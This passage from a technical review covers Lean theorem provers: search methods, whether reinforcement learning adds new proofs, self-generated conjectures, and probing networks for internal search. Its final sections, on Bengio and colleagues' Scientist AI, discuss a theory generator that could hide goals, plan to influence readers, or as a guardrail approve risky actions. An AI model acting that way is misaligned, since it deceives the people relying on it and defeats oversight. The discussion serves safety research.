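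Repetition is better when an attempt tends to succeed quickly or not at all. Moalla and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of spending $100 without success. Running two attempts in parallel and stopping at the first proof succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 90% for one attempt. It also costs less on average, about $10 instead of $21, because at least one attempt usually succeeds early. In the real tests, repetition also reached higher success rates than a single attempt once the budget was large enough.

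The table leaves out problem 125, on which all sixteen h1 attempts ended in a Lean timeout. Including it lowers h1's single-attempt success rate to 68.8%, slightly below the full agent's 71.7%.

Another exception is a group theory theorem from a set of qualifying-exam problems. MerLean, a system that repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller claims, proved it with Opus 4.7 in a little over three hours, using 32 pieces. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model all failed, taking 255 hours and costing $6,000 in total. h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so MerLean's way of splitting the proof wasn't necessary with a stronger model. Across 707 problems, Moalla and colleagues found only two, this theorem and problem 125, that a specialized system could solve and h1 could not with a comparable model.

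### The case for dedicated search

The companies behind these models disclose little about their training. It may have included Lean proofs, some of them possibly found by tree search. Training on fixing ordinary programs could also have taught the models to revise their work in response to error messages. The results show that a model can direct its own search with Lean's feedback, but they are not evidence that it learned to do so by imitating a search program.

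Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether small models with classical search can compete with large general models at equal compute. They point out that a search like NanoProof's can reuse goals across branches, give each subgoal its own budget and train its critic directly on finished proofs. A general model in a loop has to keep track of such things in its context, and rereading that context at every turn uses compute.

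The test of AlphaProof alone comes fairly close to an equal-cost comparison with the basic agent. AlphaProof ran for about 64 TPU-hours on each of the nine problems, which would cost around $140 at the rate Tsoukalas and colleagues give, and found no proofs. The basic agent typically needed tens to hundreds of dollars for a success. However, AlphaProof ran without test-time reinforcement learning, which it uses for the hardest problems. The two systems also use very different models, and neither price includes training.

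Some evidence suggests that adding search to a general model helps with software. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* tested models on writing Lean programs and proving them correct. In its better search method, one model oversees several lines of work and chooses which to continue. This method solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks than a plain loop and used fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest tasks. In AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, the added components helped mainly on hard problems.

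Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the basic agent with only AlphaProof added, which isolates what a dedicated tree search adds to a strong general model. The two versions performed equally well, within the margin of error, on four of the six problems. The version with AlphaProof was more efficient on the other two, including problem 125.

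## Does training add new proofs or make known ones likelier?

A prover can score higher after training without being able to prove anything new. Training may only have made it more likely to write proofs that the starting model would have found with more attempts, an effect researchers call sharpening.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. A model proves the easy problems in 20% of its attempts and the hard ones in 1%, where an attempt is one complete written proof. Training then raises the success rate on the easy problems to 80%.

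| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5% | 96.2% |
| After, hard problems still at 1% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| After, hard problems down to 0.1% | 40.1% | 61.3% |

In both cases, pass@1 nearly quadruples. The result in the last row is possible because every update changes the same network. If the model learns to begin every proof in the way that works on the easy problems, it will seldom try what the hard ones need.

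A language model gives every possible proof some probability, so any model would eventually find any proof. A "new" proof can therefore only mean one that the model was unlikely to find before training in a feasible number of attempts.

In models that reason in ordinary language, training can make known solutions likelier without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. The share of held-out problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another of their comparisons, on 30 contest problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the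 starting model had also solved.

Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts. Several provers, including Goedel-Prover-V2, learned partly from a stronger model's output, so practice on their own proofs can't account for all of their gains. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the starting model.

### A bias towards likely proofs

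He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found sharpening in Lean as well. They took the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before its reinforcement learning and applied the same kind of reinforcement learning, GRPO, with 32 proofs per theorem. Training made one pass over 9,600 theorems, most of which InternLM2.5-StepProver had already proved. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts per theorem. Its advantage shrank with more attempts, and near the tested maximum of 512 it did worse.

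Only rare proofs can improve the score when the model gets many attempts. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% likelier, roughly the point at which GRPO stops pushing a proof's probability up in a single update. If the model proves a theorem half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already 100%. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

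GRPO mostly failed to reinforce correct proofs that were unlikely under the starting model. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked each group of proofs by their probability under that model and checked which correct ones had become likelier by the end of training. The highest-ranked proofs usually had, while the lowest-ranked almost never had. GRPO's formula doesn't favor likely proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes to the network. They saw the same bias in a toy task where a small network chose among 128 actions.

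Their remedy is to pay less for likely proofs. An incorrect proof still earns 0, and a correct one earns

r = 1 − 0.25 × (32 − rank) / 32

where the likeliest of the 32 proofs has rank 0. It earns 0.75 if it is correct, while a correct proof at the other end earns almost 1. This can even reverse the direction of training. If 30 of the 32 proofs are correct and the two failures are the least likely, the average reward is 0.81, so training makes the likeliest proof less likely although it is correct.

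Taking two or three update steps on each batch of proofs, instead of one, also helped. The likely proofs soon reach the 20% limit, so the later steps act on the rare ones. Each extra step adds about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved. Every theorem got 32 attempts, all made before the model had trained on that theorem.

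| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two update steps | 8,008 |
| Corrected reward, one update step | 8,023 |
| Corrected reward, two update steps | 8,065 |

Training with standard GRPO solved a net 8% of the theorems that the untrained model missed, and training with the corrected reward and two steps solved a net 19%. Every version except standard GRPO also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone prevented the decline in performance with many attempts but produced little improvement.

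He and colleagues then trained on 11,000 harder theorems and compared the result with DeepSeek's own version of the model after reinforcement learning.

| | Held-out, pass@32 | Held-out, pass@128 | miniF2F test, pass@32 | miniF2F test, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 83.1% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek's training | 84.8% | 87.5% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Corrected reward | 84.3% | 88.8% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

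On the held-out theorems, the lead from DeepSeek's training shrinks from 6.5 points to 4.4 as the number of attempts increases, while the lead from the corrected reward hardly changes. However, the margins of error are close to one point, and this difference does not appear on miniF2F.

DeepSeek's model is also a counterexample to the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making known proofs likelier. When Xin, Ren and colleagues tested it on miniF2F, its lead over the starting model grew from 1.6 percentage points with 3,200 attempts per problem to 2.8 points with 102,400. The larger lead is only about seven problems, but sharpening alone would have made the lead shrink. They had trained the model on theorems it proved only some of the time, which may have helped.

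### Loss of diversity

A sharpened model tends to write the same few proofs repeatedly. In the standard run by He and colleagues, the number of different proofs per training step fell steadily. With the corrected reward and two update steps, it fell at first and then recovered. Goedel-Prover-V2 had a related problem, as its scores for 32 attempts dropped late in training.

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning, solved 42 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem and no more with 64. When Burton gave the model 15 fixed outlines of tactics to follow, it solved about 12 more problems with only 16 attempts each. Paraphrasing the prompts made no difference, and adding irrelevant comments to the Lean code lowered the score. The model could evidently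 write other kinds of proof but seldom started one without an outline.

However, 42 problems is only 17%, whereas He and colleagues measured 49.2% for the same model with 32 attempts. Something else in Burton's set-up probably lowered the model's score, and the outlines may have compensated for that. In He and colleagues' test, the model already proved 47.1% after supervised training, before reinforcement learning. This counts against Burton's conclusion that reinforcement learning created the model's proving ability, which Burton bases on the base model proving nothing.

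### STP: a prover that writes its own practice problems

Corrected rewards can't help with a theorem the model never proves, because there is no correct proof to reward. Polu and colleagues addressed this with a program that generated inequalities of graded difficulty. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained the prover itself to write new statements.

1. As conjecturer, the model reads a statement, a proof of it and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a related statement.
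2. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each statement in the dataset that it has not proved yet.
3. The prover trains on correct proofs, except those of statements that it proves at least half the time.
4. The conjecturer trains on new statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

Dong and Ma also discard statements that are long compared with their proofs, since these are often complicated without being interesting. They give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, because in early experiments the conjecturer drifted towards algebra whatever the topic of the original statement.

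STP started from the same model as He and colleagues' experiments. In 241 million attempts, it proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a set of machine-translated problems. InternLM2.5-StepProver, which used no conjectures, had proved 13.2% of its version of the collection. That system used another model and a tree search, so Dong and Ma also ran plain expert iteration from their own starting model with the same number of proofs per round. STP clearly outperformed this too. The maximum possible score is well below 100% because many of the translations are faulty. Of 20 unproved statements Dong and Ma checked by hand, only seven were provable.

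An experiment in Isabelle shows why plain expert iteration stalls. When the prover had proved 11.4% of the collection, only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements succeeded, and retraining on so few proofs changes almost nothing. At the same stage, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so each round still produced many new proofs to train on.

STP's advantage also holds with many attempts on problems outside LeanWorkbook.

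| | miniF2F test, pass@128 | miniF2F test, pass@3,200 | ProofNet test, pass@128 | ProofNet test, pass@3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| STP, LeanWorkbook only | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| STP, all training statements | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

The last row includes practice on the validation halves of both benchmarks, so the middle row is the better test. On miniF2F, STP's lead in that row grows from 6.8 points to 7.8 as the attempts increase. With 128 attempts, the middle-row STP model does about as well as the starting model did with 102,400 (57.4%), and with 3,200 it does clearly better. If training only made the starting model's proofs more likely, some of the proofs STP found would have to be ones that the starting model finds less than once in 100,000 attempts.

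Dong and Ma tested how much the conjectures helped by leaving them out and retraining the final model on only the LeanWorkbook proofs that STP had found. This lowered pass@128 from 61.2% to 58.3% on miniF2F and from 19.5% to 17.4% on ProofNet. The test probably understates the conjectures' value, since they had helped STP find many of those proofs.

### Conjectures aimed at unsolved problems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, which is the strongest evidence from Lean that varied training can go further than ordinary reinforcement learning. The seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 worked on the same 3,323 fairly hard problems for about 200 rounds, making eight attempts at each problem per round. For every unsolved problem, a conjecturer wrote a simpler related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored how useful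 the new problem looked and how clearly it was stated.

Reinforcement learning on the original problems alone left 1,346 of them unsolved after four million attempts. The version with conjectures solved almost 10% of these after eight million. It had twice as many attempts, but the curves Bailey and colleagues fitted to both runs level off about seven points apart. Some of the 1,346 may be impossible to prove, because a language model did the final check for faulty statements.

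The conjectures helped only when they were related to the unsolved problems. When the conjecturer was not given those problems, it still produced many statements of suitable difficulty, but they gave no advantage over having no conjectures. Removing only the guide lowered the estimated final solve rate only from 67.1% to 65.5%, even though more than 80% of the conjectures then ended up with conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues also tried a conjecturer that received no further training, as in AlphaProof's test-time learning. This helped until the prover had mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer wrote.

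Loss of proof diversity can cancel the benefit of conjectures. With a training method related to GRPO, the prover soon wrote nearly the same proof every time, so it solved a given problem in all eight attempts or in none. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, and it stopped improving. The final solve rate was no better than without conjectures.

### How sharpening can lead to new proofs

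Expert iteration can add new proofs by making known ones more likely. Suppose theorem A depends on a trick that the model uses in one in 200 attempts. With 32 attempts per round, the loop has a 15% chance of proving A each round. Training on that proof might then make the model use the trick in one in five attempts. So far this is only sharpening, because the starting model could already prove A.

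Now suppose theorem B needs the same trick and another step that the model gets right one time in 50. Before training on A, the model would prove B in one attempt out of 10,000, and afterwards in one out of 250. This raises the chance of a proof in a single round from 0.3% to 12%. Training on a proof of B can then raise the chance of proving a third theorem in the same way. The starting model could have proved B by brute force, but the number of attempts it would need multiplies with each further theorem in the chain and soon becomes impractical. OpenAI's prover probably reached its six-step inequalities this way.

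The chain breaks if the training set contains nothing between A and the hard theorems, a gap that conjectures are meant to fill. It also breaks if the trick doesn't carry over from A to B, or if training on easier theorems makes the second step rarer. The choice of training data affects that last risk. *Goedel-Prover* (2025), on the predecessor of Goedel-Prover-V2, describes keeping one proof per solved statement in each round, so a statement that the model proved once in 16 attempts counts as much as one it proved every time. But the program picks that proof at random, so when a statement has several proofs, it still usually keeps the likely kind.

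Bailey and colleagues looked for such chains in their data. For the last 300 problems the prover solved, the related conjectures became usable for training increasingly often as the solution approached. A chain would produce this trend, but so would general improvement in the prover.

### Telling the two effects apart

The most direct test compares the starting and final models on unseen problems, with thousands of attempts per problem. If training has only made known proofs likelier, the two pass@k curves meet or cross as k grows. The curves can also meet because few provable problems remain unsolved, so the test set must be hard enough to prevent this.

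For most provers, nobody has published this comparison. AlphaProof's scores at different budgets all come from the finished network. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained STP's final model further, rewarding complete proofs and penalizing individual tactics in failed ones. Its miniF2F score rose by 1.2 points with 32 attempts and by 2.5 with 64. If training only made known proofs likelier, the gain would normally be larger with 32 attempts, but 64 attempts are too few to tell whether it also added new ones.

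Totals can also hide losses. A model that gains 15 problems and loses five has the same net gain as one that gains ten and loses none. Yue and colleagues list which contest problems each model solved, but He and colleagues and Dong and Ma report only totals.

A check that takes less compute is to take a proof that only the trained model found and calculate its probability under the starting model. A probability of one in a thousand would mean that the starting model had been unlucky or had too few attempts. Even a probability of one in a billion would not show that the starting model couldn't prove the theorem, because it might prove it in another way. Yue et al. did something similar for two contest problems and found that the starting model was already likely to write the trained model's answers. He et al. computed probabilities under both models, but only for proofs sampled during training,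 not for theorems that the starting model had failed to prove.

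## Looking for search inside the network

Solve rates can't show whether a prover searches internally, so the evidence has to come from its activations. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have located internal search in a Lean prover. The closest evidence comes from changing a Lean prover's activations, training a prover to backtrack, and studying a chess network that looks ahead.

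### Steering a Lean prover

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, changed the activations of three seven-billion-parameter provers during proof search. They used pairs of prompts from Lean-STaR's training data, one with only a formal proof step and the other with an added thought in ordinary language. They averaged the activations at the end of each type of prompt over about 7,400 pairs, then subtracted the average for the plain prompts from the average for the prompts with thoughts. They added 0.8 times this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations in a few of the later layers, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

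The steered provers wrote comments explaining their steps, and their reported scores on the miniF2F test problems went up.

| Prover | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2 | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

The large gain in the last row may come from how Kirtania and Iyer counted. Their breakdown of this prover's solved problems by proof length adds up to 128 problems without steering, 128 with steering, and a "total" of 162, which is 66.4% of the benchmark. If the total includes every problem solved either with or without steering, then steering gained 34 problems and lost 34 others. A separate test of which layers to steer fits this reading, since the best group of layers scored only 51.6%. But elsewhere the paper reports 162 problems solved with steering and 117 without. On PutnamBench, the same prover solved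 six problems without steering and seven with it.

Even a solid gain would not be evidence of internal search. The prover gets the same vector at every goal, so the vector can't contain information about the tactics available at a particular goal. It works rather like an instruction to explain each step. Some of the explanations were wrong even though the proof was correct, as also happened with Lean-STaR. The experiment does suggest that researchers can change a prover's activations mid-proof without ruining its output. To find search, they would have to change something specific to the current goal.

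### Training on failed attempts

Evariste's policy was trained only on minimal proofs and had no record of what the search had already tried. In *Learn from Failure*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a prover this record and trained it to use it. They worked in intuitionistic propositional logic, where statements consist of simple propositions joined by "and", "or" and "implies". Only about 20 tactics are possible at any point, and a conventional algorithm can find the proofs and log every failed attempt.

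To prove that p implies "p or q", the algorithm assumes p and then chooses which side of the "or" to prove. If it picks q, it gets stuck, because q doesn't follow from p. The log then contains an instruction to return to the earlier step, followed by the choice of p. An and colleagues trained TrialMaster, a seven-billion-parameter model, on logs like this for about 110,000 theorems.

At each step, TrialMaster takes the whole history of its proof attempt as input, including abandoned branches, and outputs either one tactic or an instruction to return to a numbered earlier state. Lean computes the new goals, but the model's output alone determines when to leave a branch and where to resume. The attempt ends as soon as Lean rejects a tactic. The next table gives results for 1,000 theorems whose proofs are longer than any in the training data.

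| Training | Method at test time | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs only | One tactic per goal, no backtracking | 59.3% |
| Correct proofs only | Depth-first search program, ten samples per goal | 88.4% |
| Full logs, but no training to write the failed steps | Model decides when to backtrack | 75.6% |
| Full logs | Model decides when to backtrack | 88.7% |

The first row gives the raw policy's score, which papers on larger step-provers rarely report. Adding a search program to a policy trained on the same kind of data raised the score by 29 points. TrialMaster, which was trained to backtrack by itself, also scored 29 points higher, so it achieved practically all of the search program's improvement on these theorems without using one.

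An and colleagues also conclude that the model learned from the logs to propose better tactics. The comparison between 59.3% and 88.7% doesn't establish this, because only one of the two models could recover from a bad choice. The number of tactics checked in Lean is better evidence. The search program needed 31,101 checks for the whole test set, 72% more than TrialMaster. But it reached its score by sampling very varied tactics, which probably wasted many checks, and TrialMaster had to process a much longer input at every step.

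The third row is harder to explain. That model was trained with failed branches in its input and learned when to leave them, but it was not trained to write the failed steps. Its success rate was 13 points lower than TrialMaster's. An and colleagues suggest that exploring a branch that may fail gives the model a fuller view of the problem. TrialMaster may also have learned the order in which the algorithm tries things, so its histories at test time looked more like the ones it had trained on.

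TrialMaster clearly learned a search procedure as well as the results of search. Its search still happens in text, because every dead end and backtrack is written in the history. The later provers that reason in text did not learn from search logs.

Logs of this kind may not scale well. When An and colleagues chose training logs regardless of length, rather than from the shortest, the success rate fell from 88.7% to 72.4%. Ordinary mathematics also needs far larger searches. Before expert iteration, Reaper-1's median successful search had about 900 nodes, and a full written log of it would be very long.

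### Learning to backtrack from reward alone

A model may be able to learn to search without logs to imitate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn depth-first search when its only reward is for reaching a hidden goal.

In the task, an agent starts at the root of a hidden tree. At each node, it observes only the node's identity and whether the node is internal, a wrong endpoint or the goal. It can move down to any of k children or back up. Repeating a move at the same node ends the attempt.

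The network chooses its moves with two attention heads, components that look up information in the record of earlier steps. One head finds earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the moves already made there. The other responds to the type of node, raising the score for going up at a wrong endpoint and lowering it at an internal node. Once all the children of an internal node have failed, the first head has lowered the score of every downward move below the score for going up, so the agent goes back up.

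Yang and colleagues trained the network on trees with one level and then on trees with two. After the first stage, its success rate on a tree with l levels and k children per node is at most on the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹, because it doesn't reliably leave an internal node after all its children have failed. With three children per node and four levels, that is roughly one in 27. After the second stage, the network succeeds almost every time, even on deeper trees, and simulations on trees with up to four levels were consistent with this. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and the reward shrinks with time, the best policy tries those branches first and the others only if they fail.

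The researchers made the task easier by fixing in advance what kind of information each head could use, so training only had to find the right strengths. A prover also has to choose from an unlimited range of tactics rather than from k numbered moves.

As with TrialMaster, the search runs over recorded steps. The network processes the record once, outputs one move, and repeats with a longer record. Without the record, it would have no information about which child nodes it had tried. A repair prover such as Goedel-Prover-V2 has a similar record in its input, so reinforcement learning could in principle teach it to search the same way.

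### What a single pass can do

A network could also look ahead before it makes a move. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that look for a path through a network of nodes and links, all of it listed in the prompt. Two layers are enough to carry out depth-first search over a written record. With k layers, where k is at least three, a transformer can also take into account, before each move, which nodes are reachable within

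1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. That is two steps for three layers, five for five layers and 129 for ten.

The network does this look-ahead in a single pass, without writing anything out. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training can find them covers only the two-layer version. Their network also has the whole map in its input, whereas a prover would have to predict the goals that Lean returns after each tactic. Today's provers therefore have enough layers to search internally, but that doesn't make it likely that they do.

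Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained networks on a task closer to proof. The networks read a list of facts and if-then rules and answer whether a given statement follows, without writing intermediate steps. The training problems needed up to six rounds of applying the rules. On new problems in that range, increasing the number of layers from eight to 128 made direct answers about as reliable as answers with written derivations. On problems that needed more rounds, written steps still helped.

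Training the same network to write out derivations also improved its direct answers, by about 19 percentage points on average in the eight-layer version. This is some evidence that training a network to reason in text can improve how it reasons without writing out the steps, at least on simple logic problems.

Vompa and Tammet then used a probe, a simple formula that predicts a piece of information from the activations. Its predictions of which intermediate statements were provable were more accurate in networks with more layers. This fits a network that works forward from the facts and derives whatever it can. Working forward is a kind of internal reasoning, but it isn't internal search as defined here, because it doesn't involve choosing between tactics or abandoning one. Vompa and Tammet didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed, and they warn that a sufficiently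 flexible probe can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm.

### Look-ahead in chess

The best example to follow in testing provers comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original. Replacing the activations in one layer for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square would have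 lowered it only to about 37%. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues conclude that the network looks ahead along a line of play, but they did not test whether it compares several lines.

A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it takes more than one line into account, which would be closer to search. However, Leela's policy learns from the visit counts of a tree search, while most provers learn only from finished proofs. Internal search in Leela would therefore be weak evidence of internal search in AlphaProof.

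### A test for a prover

The test should use a step-prover that writes no reasoning, so that any search has to be internal. NanoProof would be a good candidate because its weights are public and its tactics are short. The goals should be ones where the right first tactic depends on what happens several steps later. Suppose the goal is "p or q", with these hypotheses:

- h₁: a
- h₂: a implies b
- h₃: b implies p
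- h₄: c implies d
- h₅: d implies q

The tactic `left` changes the goal to p, and `right` changes it to q. Lean accepts both, but only `left` leads to a proof, which continues with `apply h₃`, `apply h₂` and `exact h₁`. If a single letter changes, so that h₁ states c instead of a, only `right` leads to a proof, which continues with `apply h₅`, `apply h₄` and `exact h₁`.

1. **Check the choices.** Researchers generate many such pairs, with the names and the order shuffled and with chains of different lengths, and record how often the policy's first tactic is right. If it does no better than chance on chains of a certain length, look-ahead of that length isn't guiding its choices.
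2. **Probe for later tactics.** They train a probe to predict a later tactic from the activations just before the policy starts writing the first one. In the example, knowing that the first tactic is `left` is enough to guess `apply h₃`. The goals therefore need several possible continuations after the same first tactic, only one of which works. A probe on an untrained copy of the network provides a baseline.
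3. **Intervene.** They run the network on both versions of a goal and copy only the activations that represent the later tactic from one run into the other. They leave the activations at h₁ alone, since changing those would amount to changing the question. If the policy relies on look-ahead, `left` should become less likely and `right` more likely. Equally large changes elsewhere should have much less effect.
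4. **Change the other branch.** They alter only what the network represents about the proof of q, so that q appears provable. If this also moves the choice towards `right`, the network is using the consequences of both tactics.

Probing alone would not be enough to show that a prover searches internally. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which is about language models in general, gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but the task requires no planning. The paper counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context that leads up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar requirement, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information that a probe can find from information that affects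 the output.

A network that works forward from the facts, like those of Vompa and Tammet, might still pass all four steps. It could derive b and p from a, find that it cannot derive q, and choose `left` without evaluating any tactic. Researchers could check for this by adding an irrelevant fact e and a rule that e implies f. A network that derives everything it can would represent f as provable, while one that works back from the goal would not need to.

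### How to read the result

If changing either branch shifted the network's choice as predicted, and the network did not simply derive everything, this would be direct evidence that a prover's policy contains some internal search. If only changes to the branch it was about to choose had an effect, the network would be looking ahead along one line without comparing alternatives. To show that expert iteration was responsible for either result, researchers would also have to repeat the test on the network from before the loop and see whether the effect was weaker or covered fewer steps.

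Look-ahead inside a prover also might not determine what it writes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 difficult chess puzzles where Leela's network favored the correct move in a middle layer but chose another in its final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted the output toward safer moves. When they steered the network against this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A prover might similarly work out the right step and then write `simp` because `simp` is so often right. Researchers should therefore examine the middle layers even where the policy chooses badly.

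A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have been applied in the wrong place or to the wrong kind of pattern. It would be more convincing if the same method found look-ahead in a small network built to use it on these goals, but not in a prover that also chose the right tactics. The prover would then more likely be recognizing patterns in the hypotheses, which would also be the simplest explanation for how little search Reaper-1 needs after training.

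## What this means for models trained to propose theories

A prover that searched internally would do little harm, because Lean checks everything it writes. Internal search could matter more in a model that proposes explanations of the world, since people may act on them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, built around such a model, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain and predict but, unlike an AI agent, would have no goals of its own.

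### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI consists of a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, which are sets of statements about what is true and what causes what. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories, with more weight on the more probable ones. For example, if the grass is wet, one theory might be that it rained and another that someone left the sprinkler on.

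Each theory T gets a score:

score(T) = 2^(−L) × P(data | T)

L is the theory's length in bits, so the first factor favors simple theories. The second factor is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. A theory that is three bits longer than its rival must make the data eight times as probable to get the same score. A theory's probability is its score divided by the total score of all theories.

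Nobody can add up the scores of all possible theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that learns to produce theories with probability proportional to their scores. The training resembles expert iteration, except that the network learns from scores, including low ones, and not just from successful proposals. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried this approach only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

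*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the design in more detail. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer proposes other statements that might help. One example is a proof sketch. Suppose the Predictor's direct estimate for a conjecture is 0.6, and the Explainer then proposes a sketch. The Predictor estimates a 0.8 chance that the sketch works, which would make the conjecture true, and a 0.4 chance that the conjecture is true if the sketch fails. The new estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. A perfectly consistent Predictor would have given 0.88 from the start, but a network's quick estimates are often inconsistent, and the longer calculation should usually be more accurate.

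In this version the Explainer is the theory generator, and the Predictor, another trained model, scores its proposals.

### Why it should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. They argue that capable systems with goals tend to acquire dangerous subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. A theory generator with such a preference could favor explanations that lead people to act as it prefers. Even the goal of making accurate predictions over the long term could be dangerous, because a system could achieve it by making the world more predictable.

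The problem would be especially serious if Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, which is one of its planned uses. It would estimate the harm another AI's actions could cause and block the risky ones, so a hidden preference could lead it to approve actions it should block.

The design therefore tries to remove anything that could give the system a stake in the outcome. The system trains on a fixed dataset and never on what happens after someone uses its answers. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training objective has only one best answer to each question. The data also separate facts from claims. If someone wrote X, the dataset records only that they wrote it, and the Explainer must consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. This is meant to stop the system from imitating people, whose writing reflects their own goals.

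The 2025 paper also argues that theories with a hidden agenda would score badly, because ten extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. This is a good argument about the theories, but it doesn't apply to the network that writes them. A search procedure stored in the network's weights isn't part of any theory, so it doesn't make a theory longer or lower its score.

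Another argument from Bengio and colleagues does apply to the network. They argue that its computing capacity is limited, so planning a takeover would make its predictions worse somewhere else. This makes planning that doesn't help with the task less likely. But a search that helps the network find better theories would improve its results, so training could well favor it.

### What the generator might internalize

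The worry is that a generator trained on the results of a search could learn to search or plan for itself. It could take over the work of the search in any of the three ways a prover could, and each way has different consequences for safety.

A model trained to propose theories might make better proposals, writing good theories early without comparing them with others. Its designers want this because it moves most of the work of search into training. The main danger is that the model may rarely propose some kinds of theory, which would make the remaining theories look more certain than they are.

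Such a model might also search in text. People can read and inspect the Explainer's statements, but this helps only if the text determines the answer. Lean-STaR sometimes wrote a mistaken thought and then a correct tactic. Scientist AI ties the answer more closely to the text by calculating the final probability from the probabilities of the written statements, but how the Predictor arrives at those probabilities is still hidden.

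Internal search matters most for safety, because the network would be comparing options by a standard that nobody can read. If it judges theories by how well they explain the data, the search is useful and probably harmless. If it judges them by what people will do after reading the answer, it is planning to influence those people. Both standards could lead to the same answers during training, so good scores would not show which one the network uses.

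A model could still have goals even if it did no internal search. Bengio and colleagues say that a chess network that instantly proposes a move plans implicitly, while a program that uses tree search plans explicitly. A network trained to win at chess will choose winning moves even if it never compares two moves internally. Evidence that provers learn only to make better proposals would therefore reduce concern about hidden deliberation but not about hidden goals, which depend much more on what training rewards.

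### The 2026 safety argument

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues take up the possibility that a planner could emerge inside the Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They prove that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R measures how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. It is the largest share they make up of any group of randomly initialized Predictors with similar training losses. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any such group.

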